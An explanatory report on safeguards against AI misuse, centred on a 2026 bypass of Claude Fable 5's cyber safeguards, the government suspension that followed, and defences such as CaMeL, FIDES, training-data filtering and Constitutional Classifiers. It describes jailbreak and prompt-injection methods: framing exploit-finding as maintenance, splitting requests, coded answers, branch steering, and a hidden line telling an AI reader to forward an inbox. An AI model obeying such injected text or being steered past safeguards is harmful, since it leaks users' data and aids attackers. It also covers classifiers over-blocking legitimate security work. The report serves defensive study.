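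*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling how people use models. Fifteen rely on technology that major companies already use. However, Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises greater privacy problems than monitoring the training of a model, and that the law on it is underdeveloped. Collecting more data would also give thieves a larger target and governments more temptation to use the data for other purposes.

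### Models that nobody can recall

A company can withdraw a model it hosts, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If the company releases a safer version, attackers can keep using the old one. They can also retrain their copies to remove refusals, and some models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are easy to jailbreak without retraining.

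Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores on 3 December that the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

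If these gaps persist, banning an attacker from the best closed model may delay access to similar abilities by only a few months. That delay can still give software companies time to repair flaws and governments time to prepare for new threats. Benchmark scores may also understate the practical gap, since running a large model requires expensive computers and some expertise.

Some attackers already combine closed and open models. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished version ran on local models, so the ban prevented further development with Claude but did not stop the surveillance.

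Ansari finds that retraining can remove the controls inside a model, although controls outside it may survive. For example, a cloud company can close the account of a customer who rents its computers to run an open-weight model. Banks, email providers and the police may also detect crimes committed with the model. None of them can do much about a user who runs the model on their own computer and has not yet done anything that others can see.

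## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government had responded with an export-control order. Anthropic restored service on 1 July with an additional safeguard. Few other cases let us compare red-teaming and post-deployment review on the same model. Outsiders tested Fable 5 heavily before its release, and several parties examined the weakness Amazon found within weeks after the release.

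### Testing before the launch

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is the public version. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was at first available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, warns that without safeguards, people could use the model to cause serious damage. When Fable's classifiers detect a request in a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

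According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which the statement defines as a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. The launch announcement uses a stricter definition, requiring that a user be able to work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Under either definition, testers could find many smaller weaknesses and still report no universal jailbreak.

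Xander Davies, however, a tester who leads red-teaming at the UK institute, wrote on launch day that he and a colleague had developed a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access. The Stack reported that the jailbreak got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, it sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent. Davies described this as substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak.

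Anthropic acknowledged the institute's progress in the launch announcement but not in its statement of 12 June, where it said only that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. According to the announcement, an outside bug bounty also produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Two specialists found more in a few days than others did in this much longer search, which is a good reason to distrust hours as a measure of testing.

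### Amazon's report

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and is a Glasswing partner. Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 software with known security flaws. In an article of 15 June, Kahn (2026) explains that the model refused to look for security problems but did much the same work when the researchers presented it as ordinary maintenance. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so its answer could also show an attacker where the flaw is.

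Anthropic's 30 June account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company's earlier statement had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two people familiar with Amazon. In their account, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the cyber abilities of other companies' models worried him too.

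Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a call Amazon made to share its report, and says at least five other companies also contacted officials. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments sometimes seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

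| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 14 June | Anthropic's senior technical staff have arrived in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks have ended without agreement |
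| 26 June | The government allows some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### The order

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat to national security.

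The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

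The order also interrupted red-teaming. In commentary quoted by The Stack, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that while the ban lasted, the UK institute could not help Anthropic with the weaknesses that worried the US government.

### The government's reasons

White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's side in public. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had identified the jailbreak, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Sacks said they reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

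The best argument for the order is Anthropic's own description of the model. The company says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only Fable's safeguards keep those abilities from the public. If a simple change of wording defeats one of those safeguards, officials cannot know at once what else will get through, and they may reasonably prefer a short interruption to the risk of attacks on banks or hospitals. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

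The bypass may not have been the only reason for the suspension. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reports that the restrictions followed suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on The Washington Post, describe an earlier dispute over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

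Anthropic and the administration had also fallen out over military use of Claude. Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the order, according to Tom's Hardware. Still, officials seem to have had wider concerns than the bypass, because the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had access without Fable's cyber safeguards and so had no need to bypass them.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It reasoned that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so recalling models on that basis would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

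Evidence from contests and independent tests supports the premise. The conclusion holds only if the government applies the standard to every developer, but officials said they were concerned with models at Mythos's level or above. The objection is still strong for those models. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass, while many AI security experts said no known technique could provide them.

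Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the research, because Amazon had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. According to Kahn, she also wrote that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model less useful for defence.

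About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could review code similarly, so the order took a tool from defenders without denying attackers much. The argument is persuasive about the work Amazon's researchers got Fable to do, but it leaves open what else Fable might have done in response to the same trick.

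Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on legal powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those that people use only through an API.

### The safety margin and three grades of jailbreak

In its account of 30 June, Anthropic argued that Amazon's bypass had not reached anything dangerous. The argument depends on which requests the company's classifiers block. They block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities, which could come from either a defender or an attacker. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

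A wide margin can also limit the damage from a jailbreak. Suppose a guard scores requests from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, truly harmful requests normally score at least 70, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 20. If the guard blocks scores above 65, a harmful request that would have scored 80 now scores 60 and gets through. If the guard blocks scores above 40, it still stops that request, and the jailbreak only lets through requests that would have scored between 40 and 60. But a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look completely innocent would get past either threshold.

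Anthropic uses the margin to divide jailbreaks into three grades:

| Grade | What the jailbreak unlocks | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones | Very unlikely to cause harm |
| Narrow harmful | Some specific harmful behaviour | Usually low to moderate severity |
| Universal | An entire class of harmful behaviour | The most serious |

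Anthropic graded every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor, including Amazon's. The grading rests on the company's own judgement, since Anthropic decided where the margin ends and published the grades after the dispute had begun. It is also hard to reconcile with Davies's account of malicious answers and malicious actions by an agent, unless Anthropic judged them less dangerous than he did.

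Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* drew attention to a separate public claim of a jailbreak. Anthropic's general position on 12 June was that the jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either harmless answers or minor findings that gave no help specific to Mythos.

### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. According to Anthropic, many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, also found the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

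The comparison is a sensible way to judge severity, because a jailbreak adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. The detailed results come only from Anthropic, although the open letter's signatories made a similar claim about other models.

However, the test compared the models only on the flaws in Amazon's report, and a task that even a weak model can complete is too easy to show what a stronger model could add. The results support Anthropic's claim that the report revealed no ability unique to Mythos, but they do not show how much Fable 5 would have helped someone who used the same bypass on better-protected software.

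### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Fable 5 tells the user when it has blocked a request and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

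The 99 per cent figure also comes from Anthropic alone. The company did not state how many attempts it made or what counted as a case. Even with a failure rate just under 1 per cent, a persistent attacker could eventually succeed, though perhaps only in getting one of those vague answers. The figure also applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for reworded versions. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, guards trained this way worked less well on more distant variants.

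Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Anthropic's account is the only source for this praise. If it is fair, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards even before the repair.

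Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Moussouris's prediction was therefore partly right. Anthropic could block the technique, but only by also blocking some of the work she wanted to protect. Passing flagged requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the inconvenience, but may also reduce the security benefit, because Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests.

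### The return and later changes

Mythos 5 returned first. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported that Anthropic had won approval to restore some access after resolving the administration's national security concerns. By 27 June, several agencies had decided that Fable 5 could safely return, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had not yet agreed. The government lifted the controls three days later, and Fortune (2026) confirmed that both models were available again to their respective users.

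Anthropic then opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also began setting up a team to monitor the main channels for such reports around the clock. These measures address a weakness that the June dispute exposed, since an outsider's report is of little use until someone at the company judges how urgent it is.

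SecurityBrief UK described a further announcement in which Anthropic gave more detail on what the wider safety margin blocks. Many of the blocked actions are routine in professional security testing, and Anthropic intends to restrict them until it has better ways of limiting access to trusted users. It does not aim to block all searches for vulnerabilities. It considers finding flaws that other models or tools can already find lower-risk, and debugging, patching and incident response harmless. The classifiers can still block a harmless request if they do not clearly identify it as safe.

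FAR.AI's later tests found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but they were not designed to find narrow bypasses like Amazon's.

### Lessons from a single case

Red-teaming before launch did not prevent the release of a model with a bypass, which Amazon's researchers had found by 11 June. This is consistent with Anthropic's published result, which was only that its testers had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also warned at launch that smaller jailbreaks were likely. The case is better evidence against treating "no universal jailbreak" as a general assurance than against red-teaming itself, since further red-teaming, by Amazon, revealed the bypass.

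Correction took 18 days, counting from the order to the lifting of the controls. This does not reliably show how fast Anthropic can repair a safeguard, because the period included negotiations and reviews by several agencies, and the company has not published when the classifier was ready. Anthropic also had an exceptional reason to hurry while its most capable models were offline, so it might take longer to fix a bypass that attracts no attention from the White House.

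The case provides even less evidence about monitoring. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks on Fable 5, but Amazon's researchers were testing the model and reported the bypass themselves, which a criminal would not have done. These events also don't show whether the suspension prevented an attack, or how many similar bypasses remain undiscovered in other models.

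More testing might not have settled the dispute, because the two sides measured severity differently. Anthropic looked at how much help the bypass gave beyond what other models already offered, while officials were concerned about how powerful the model was behind its safeguards. There was no agreed scale for comparing these concerns, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the government ordered the suspension.

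## Technical safeguards that do not depend on finding every attack

Anthropic could train a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 only after Amazon's researchers had found a way around the existing ones. Developers could also protect against attacks that nobody has found yet by limiting what an agent can do, keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, surrounding the model with several classifiers, or reserving its strongest abilities for people whose identity they have checked.

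### Limiting what an agent can do

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They therefore propose limiting what agents can do, so that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees.

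| Design | Restriction | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get the answer about their own document wrong |
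| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the information that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted text | Corrupt the information that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the action that the request leads to |

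CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is a code-then-execute design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it combines the separation of two models with an older idea from computer security, in which every piece of data carries a record of where it came from and who may read it.

Suppose that the owner of a bakery asks an email assistant to find a new flour supplier's address in the latest message about flour and send the supplier next month's order. An attacker wrote that message. It gives a false address, and a hidden line tells any AI reader to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. With CaMeL, the assistant would work as follows:

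1. The planning model receives the owner's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the address, opens the order and sends it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the message without showing it to the planning model, so the hidden line cannot change the program.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns an address. Even if the hidden line takes complete control of this model, the inbox stays where it is, because the program has no step for forwarding it. But the model may return the attacker's address.
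4. The interpreter attaches tags to both values. The address gets a tag showing that it came from an outside message, and the order gets one limiting it to staff and known suppliers.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy (a rule that the developer has written as code) checks the tags. The address does not belong to a known supplier, so the interpreter blocks the email.

Separating the two models prevents an attacker from adding steps to the plan, a property researchers call control-flow integrity. The tags and policies deal with false information inside a step the user requested. The policy check is an action monitor, and Amer and colleagues proved that such a monitor can be exact under certain conditions.

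The main drawback is that the policy can also block legitimate emails. In this example, it would have blocked the email even if the address had been genuine, because a new supplier is not yet a known one. The owner would have to approve the address or send the order herself.

### What CaMeL's protection costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used, and completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. In later tests, CaMeL again stopped nearly all attacks but did not always complete about as many tasks as an undefended agent.

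In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. The table counts only attacks whose runs finished.

| Test | Policies | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
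| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| Banking tasks, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 70.8% |
| Banking tasks, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 37.5% |
| Whole benchmark, adapted version | As released | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |

With the policies off, only 5 of 622 attacks on the banking tasks succeeded. Turning the policies on stopped all five but nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. Still, the benchmark probably understates the policies' value. Garby and colleagues point out that in two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain. An attacker who knew the likely plan would try to insert false data instead, which the policies are designed to stop.

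The completion rates are also rough, since with 16 tasks the margin of error is more than 20 percentage points either way. In *SecureClaw*, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own design completed 59. The researchers were presenting a rival design, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL for its best performance.

More precise rules can recover much of the lost usefulness. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies for an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent completed 33.2 per cent of harmless tasks under the stricter policy and 62.5 per cent under the other, which had separate rules for individual actions and their details. It completed 83.7 per cent with only the benchmark's own tool filter.

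Garby and colleagues built an agent that lets the planning model approve certain uses of untrusted data before reading any of it. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the agent had been given the same request, to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. Rules about where data came from cannot be used to distinguish a real bill from a false one in the same place. CaMeL's designers had excluded this kind of attack from their guarantees.

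CaMeL also makes an agent more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence.

Some of these drawbacks should shrink as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without policies on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the data turned out to require a step that the planning model had not written into its program.

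### Where the guarantee stops

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a system of several agents can be insecure even when each agent uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A second agent fetched the applications from a database where an attacker had planted an instruction. The coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, based its plan on it, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

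The researchers' remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels and have the interpreter refuse any instruction that contains data from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. These rates are averages across models that differed widely. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the GPT-5.5 result may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak for that model.

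Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. It is hard to write a policy about clicks because a click can close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer, whereas a command to send an email always means the same thing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design by having the planner write out alternatives for whatever the screen might show. The plans grew from an average of about 4 branches to about 40. The protected agents kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of the best unprotected ones.

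An attacker cannot add a branch to such a plan but may be able to choose which one the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". For example, most plans for browsing the web include a step for dismissing cookie notices. If a malicious advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the agent may follow that step and click on it. The researchers tried comparing the picture on the screen with the page's code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first had found. They devised attacks that bypassed each check.

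CaMeL's policies, like the monitors Ray studied, cannot require that something happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues work around this by checking the program before it runs. Their system maps every order in which the program's steps could occur, then uses a standard verification tool to look for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of the path and tries again. Because the map is simplified, the check can reject safe programs.

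In May 2026 Microsoft added a related design, FIDES, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public reports of software faults. A hostile report causes the agent to open a file of passwords and try to post the contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent open the file but labels the contents private, then blocks the comment because private material may not be posted publicly. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES can let the main model read untrusted text and choose its next step, although it hides such text by default.

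Microsoft calls FIDES experimental and lists its weaknesses. If a developer forgets to label a source, the software treats the material as trusted and public. Once an agent has read something untrusted, the rest of the session counts as untrusted, which can block a lot of legitimate work. Developers can require a person's approval for an action instead of blocking it, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

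### Removing knowledge before training

Restrictions on tools don't stop a model from giving a user dangerous information, and nobody can enforce them on an open-weight model that someone runs at home. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to protect open-weight models by keeping them from learning such information.

The researchers chose knowledge related to biological weapons as their test case and filtered the training text in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 specialised biology documents. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went directly into the training set. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power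 needed for training. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filters. They measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. They found that always picking the longest answer would get 46 per cent right, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder test, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

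The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed, and the models still had much less knowledge of that material than the unfiltered one. Attackers could undo earlier protections in several hundred steps or fewer. Circuit breaking, one of these protections, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless encyclopaedia articles, whereas the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge after such retraining.

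This is a large improvement, but each attack used only two chips for about 17 hours, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would resist a company or government with thousands of chips. An attacker also needs a good collection of the missing texts, which is easier to get for published science than for secret weapons research.

The protection failed when the prompt contained the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, and the combination also resisted several other attacks better than either method alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

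O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model offers limited help in such cases, because anyone who can find the right document can read it without the model. This argument holds for looking up a fact, but it is less convincing for a capable model that could combine twenty papers and explain why an experiment had failed.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology in place of the facts. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because it made them familiar with the vocabulary.

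It is unclear whether the results would carry over to the largest models, which might infer some of the missing facts from the science left in their training data. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A model can be useful to most people without much information about dangerous viruses, but a model that repairs software needs information about security flaws. Filtering doesn't prevent prompt injection, because following an injected instruction to forward an inbox takes no special knowledge.

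When O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they judged the results.

### Constitutional Classifiers

When a model runs on a company's own computers, developers can put safeguards around it and leave its knowledge intact. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards Anthropic developed against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

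The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write many examples of both kinds. Programs translate and reword these examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. The researchers then train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer again with each new token and can stop it partway through. If a new danger appears, the developer edits the list and generates new examples. The classifiers can recognise some attacks that were not among the examples, but only as far as they have learned what dangerous content looks like in general.

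Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95 per cent of test jailbreaks, while the unguarded model blocked 14 per cent. Its refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and it took 23.7 per cent more computing to run.

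The defenders did less well in a public challenge in February 2025, when somebody passed all eight levels within six days, after participants had spent a combined 3,700 hours or so (The Decoder, 2025). HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that, of 339 participants, four teams shared $55,000. One team had found a universal jailbreak, another had found a borderline universal one, and the other two had used a series of separate jailbreaks.

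In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute many of the remaining failures to the two guards working separately. An attacker could scatter the parts of a request through harmless material, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent to a guard that had not read the question. The paper's new "exchange classifier" reads the question and answer together. It found more attacks but cost 50% more to run.

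To reduce the computation needed, they added a probe, which calculates a danger score from numbers the protected model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation. It checks all traffic and passes the most suspicious 5.5 per cent to a larger classifier, and the system then decides using both scores.

The table compares four versions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

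| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk flaws found | Added computing cost, older guards = 100 | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older guards (separate input and output) | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

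The new system clearly uses less computation, but it is less certain that it is more secure. If it failed as often as the older guards, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts. Assuming flaws turn up at random, they would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new system's final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper, but their own copy of the older system had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent.

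At a rate of 0.05 per cent, the system blocks one request in 2,000. Most users will never notice, but the blocked requests are unlikely to be spread evenly. A virology student will be blocked far more often than someone who wants a recipe, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Experts outside the bounty found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A few months later, Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that also got past Anthropic's deployed guard. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak therefore shows that the guard is hard for people to beat by hand, but it is weaker evidence that the guard would stop an automated attack.

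### The arithmetic of layers

Sharma and colleagues describe their guards as layers that cover for each other's gaps. How much a second layer adds depends on which attacks it stops. The chance that an attack gets past two guards is

chance that the first misses it × chance that the second misses it, given that the first did.

If two guards each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1 per cent. If both have trouble with the same disguises, the second might miss half of the attacks that get past the first, and together they would miss 10% × 50% = 5 per cent. Each guard would still miss 10 per cent when tested alone, so a developer can discover the difference only by testing them together.

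Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence on how to choose layers. Two classifiers that read the same text tended to make the same mistakes. The probe uses the model's internal activity, and its mistakes were more independent of theirs. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though one of the two classifiers took more compute to run than the probe.

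The multiplication above applies when either guard can block a request on its own. In Anthropic's final system, the larger classifier reads only the requests that the probe flags, so an attack the probe misses never reaches it. If two guards each missed 10 per cent of attacks independently, and both had to flag a request to block it, attacks would succeed 1 − (90% × 90%) = 19 per cent of the time. Developers avoid this by setting a low threshold for flagging at the first stage. This causes many false alarms, but the second stage clears most of them, so the system still blocks few harmless requests.

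These averages do not apply to an attacker who already has a method that defeats every layer. Layers help most by making such methods rarer and slower to find.

### Restricting strong abilities to verified users

A safeguard has to treat a security engineer and a thief the same way if they ask the same question. Verified access lets a company keep strict safeguards for the public and relax them for people it has checked. Anthropic, for example, plans to keep Fable 5's wide safety margin until it has better ways to limit some abilities to trusted users.

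OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, has three levels of access to the GPT-5.5 family, according to Black & White Path's *OpenAI Enforces Phishing‑Resistant MFA for High‑Privilege AI Accounts Starting June 1 2026*. Everyone gets the ordinary model with standard safeguards. Approved defenders get a version that refuses less often when they analyse malicious software or check a fix. The most permissive version is for authorised attempts to break into systems, and its users must pass stronger checks.

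According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual applicants must show government identification and pass a bank-style identity check. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* adds that they need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test.

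The hardware key makes a stolen password useless. It does not stop a member who lends out an account or plans a crime, and malicious software on a member's computer could still use a session after the member logs in.

There is little evidence on how often people evade these checks. Anthropic's reports describe stolen keys, resellers and thousands of fraudulent accounts, but those attackers got past ordinary account controls, not identity checks of this kind. Their efforts do show that some groups have the money and patience to try. A more relevant case is the reported suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, but this is unconfirmed.

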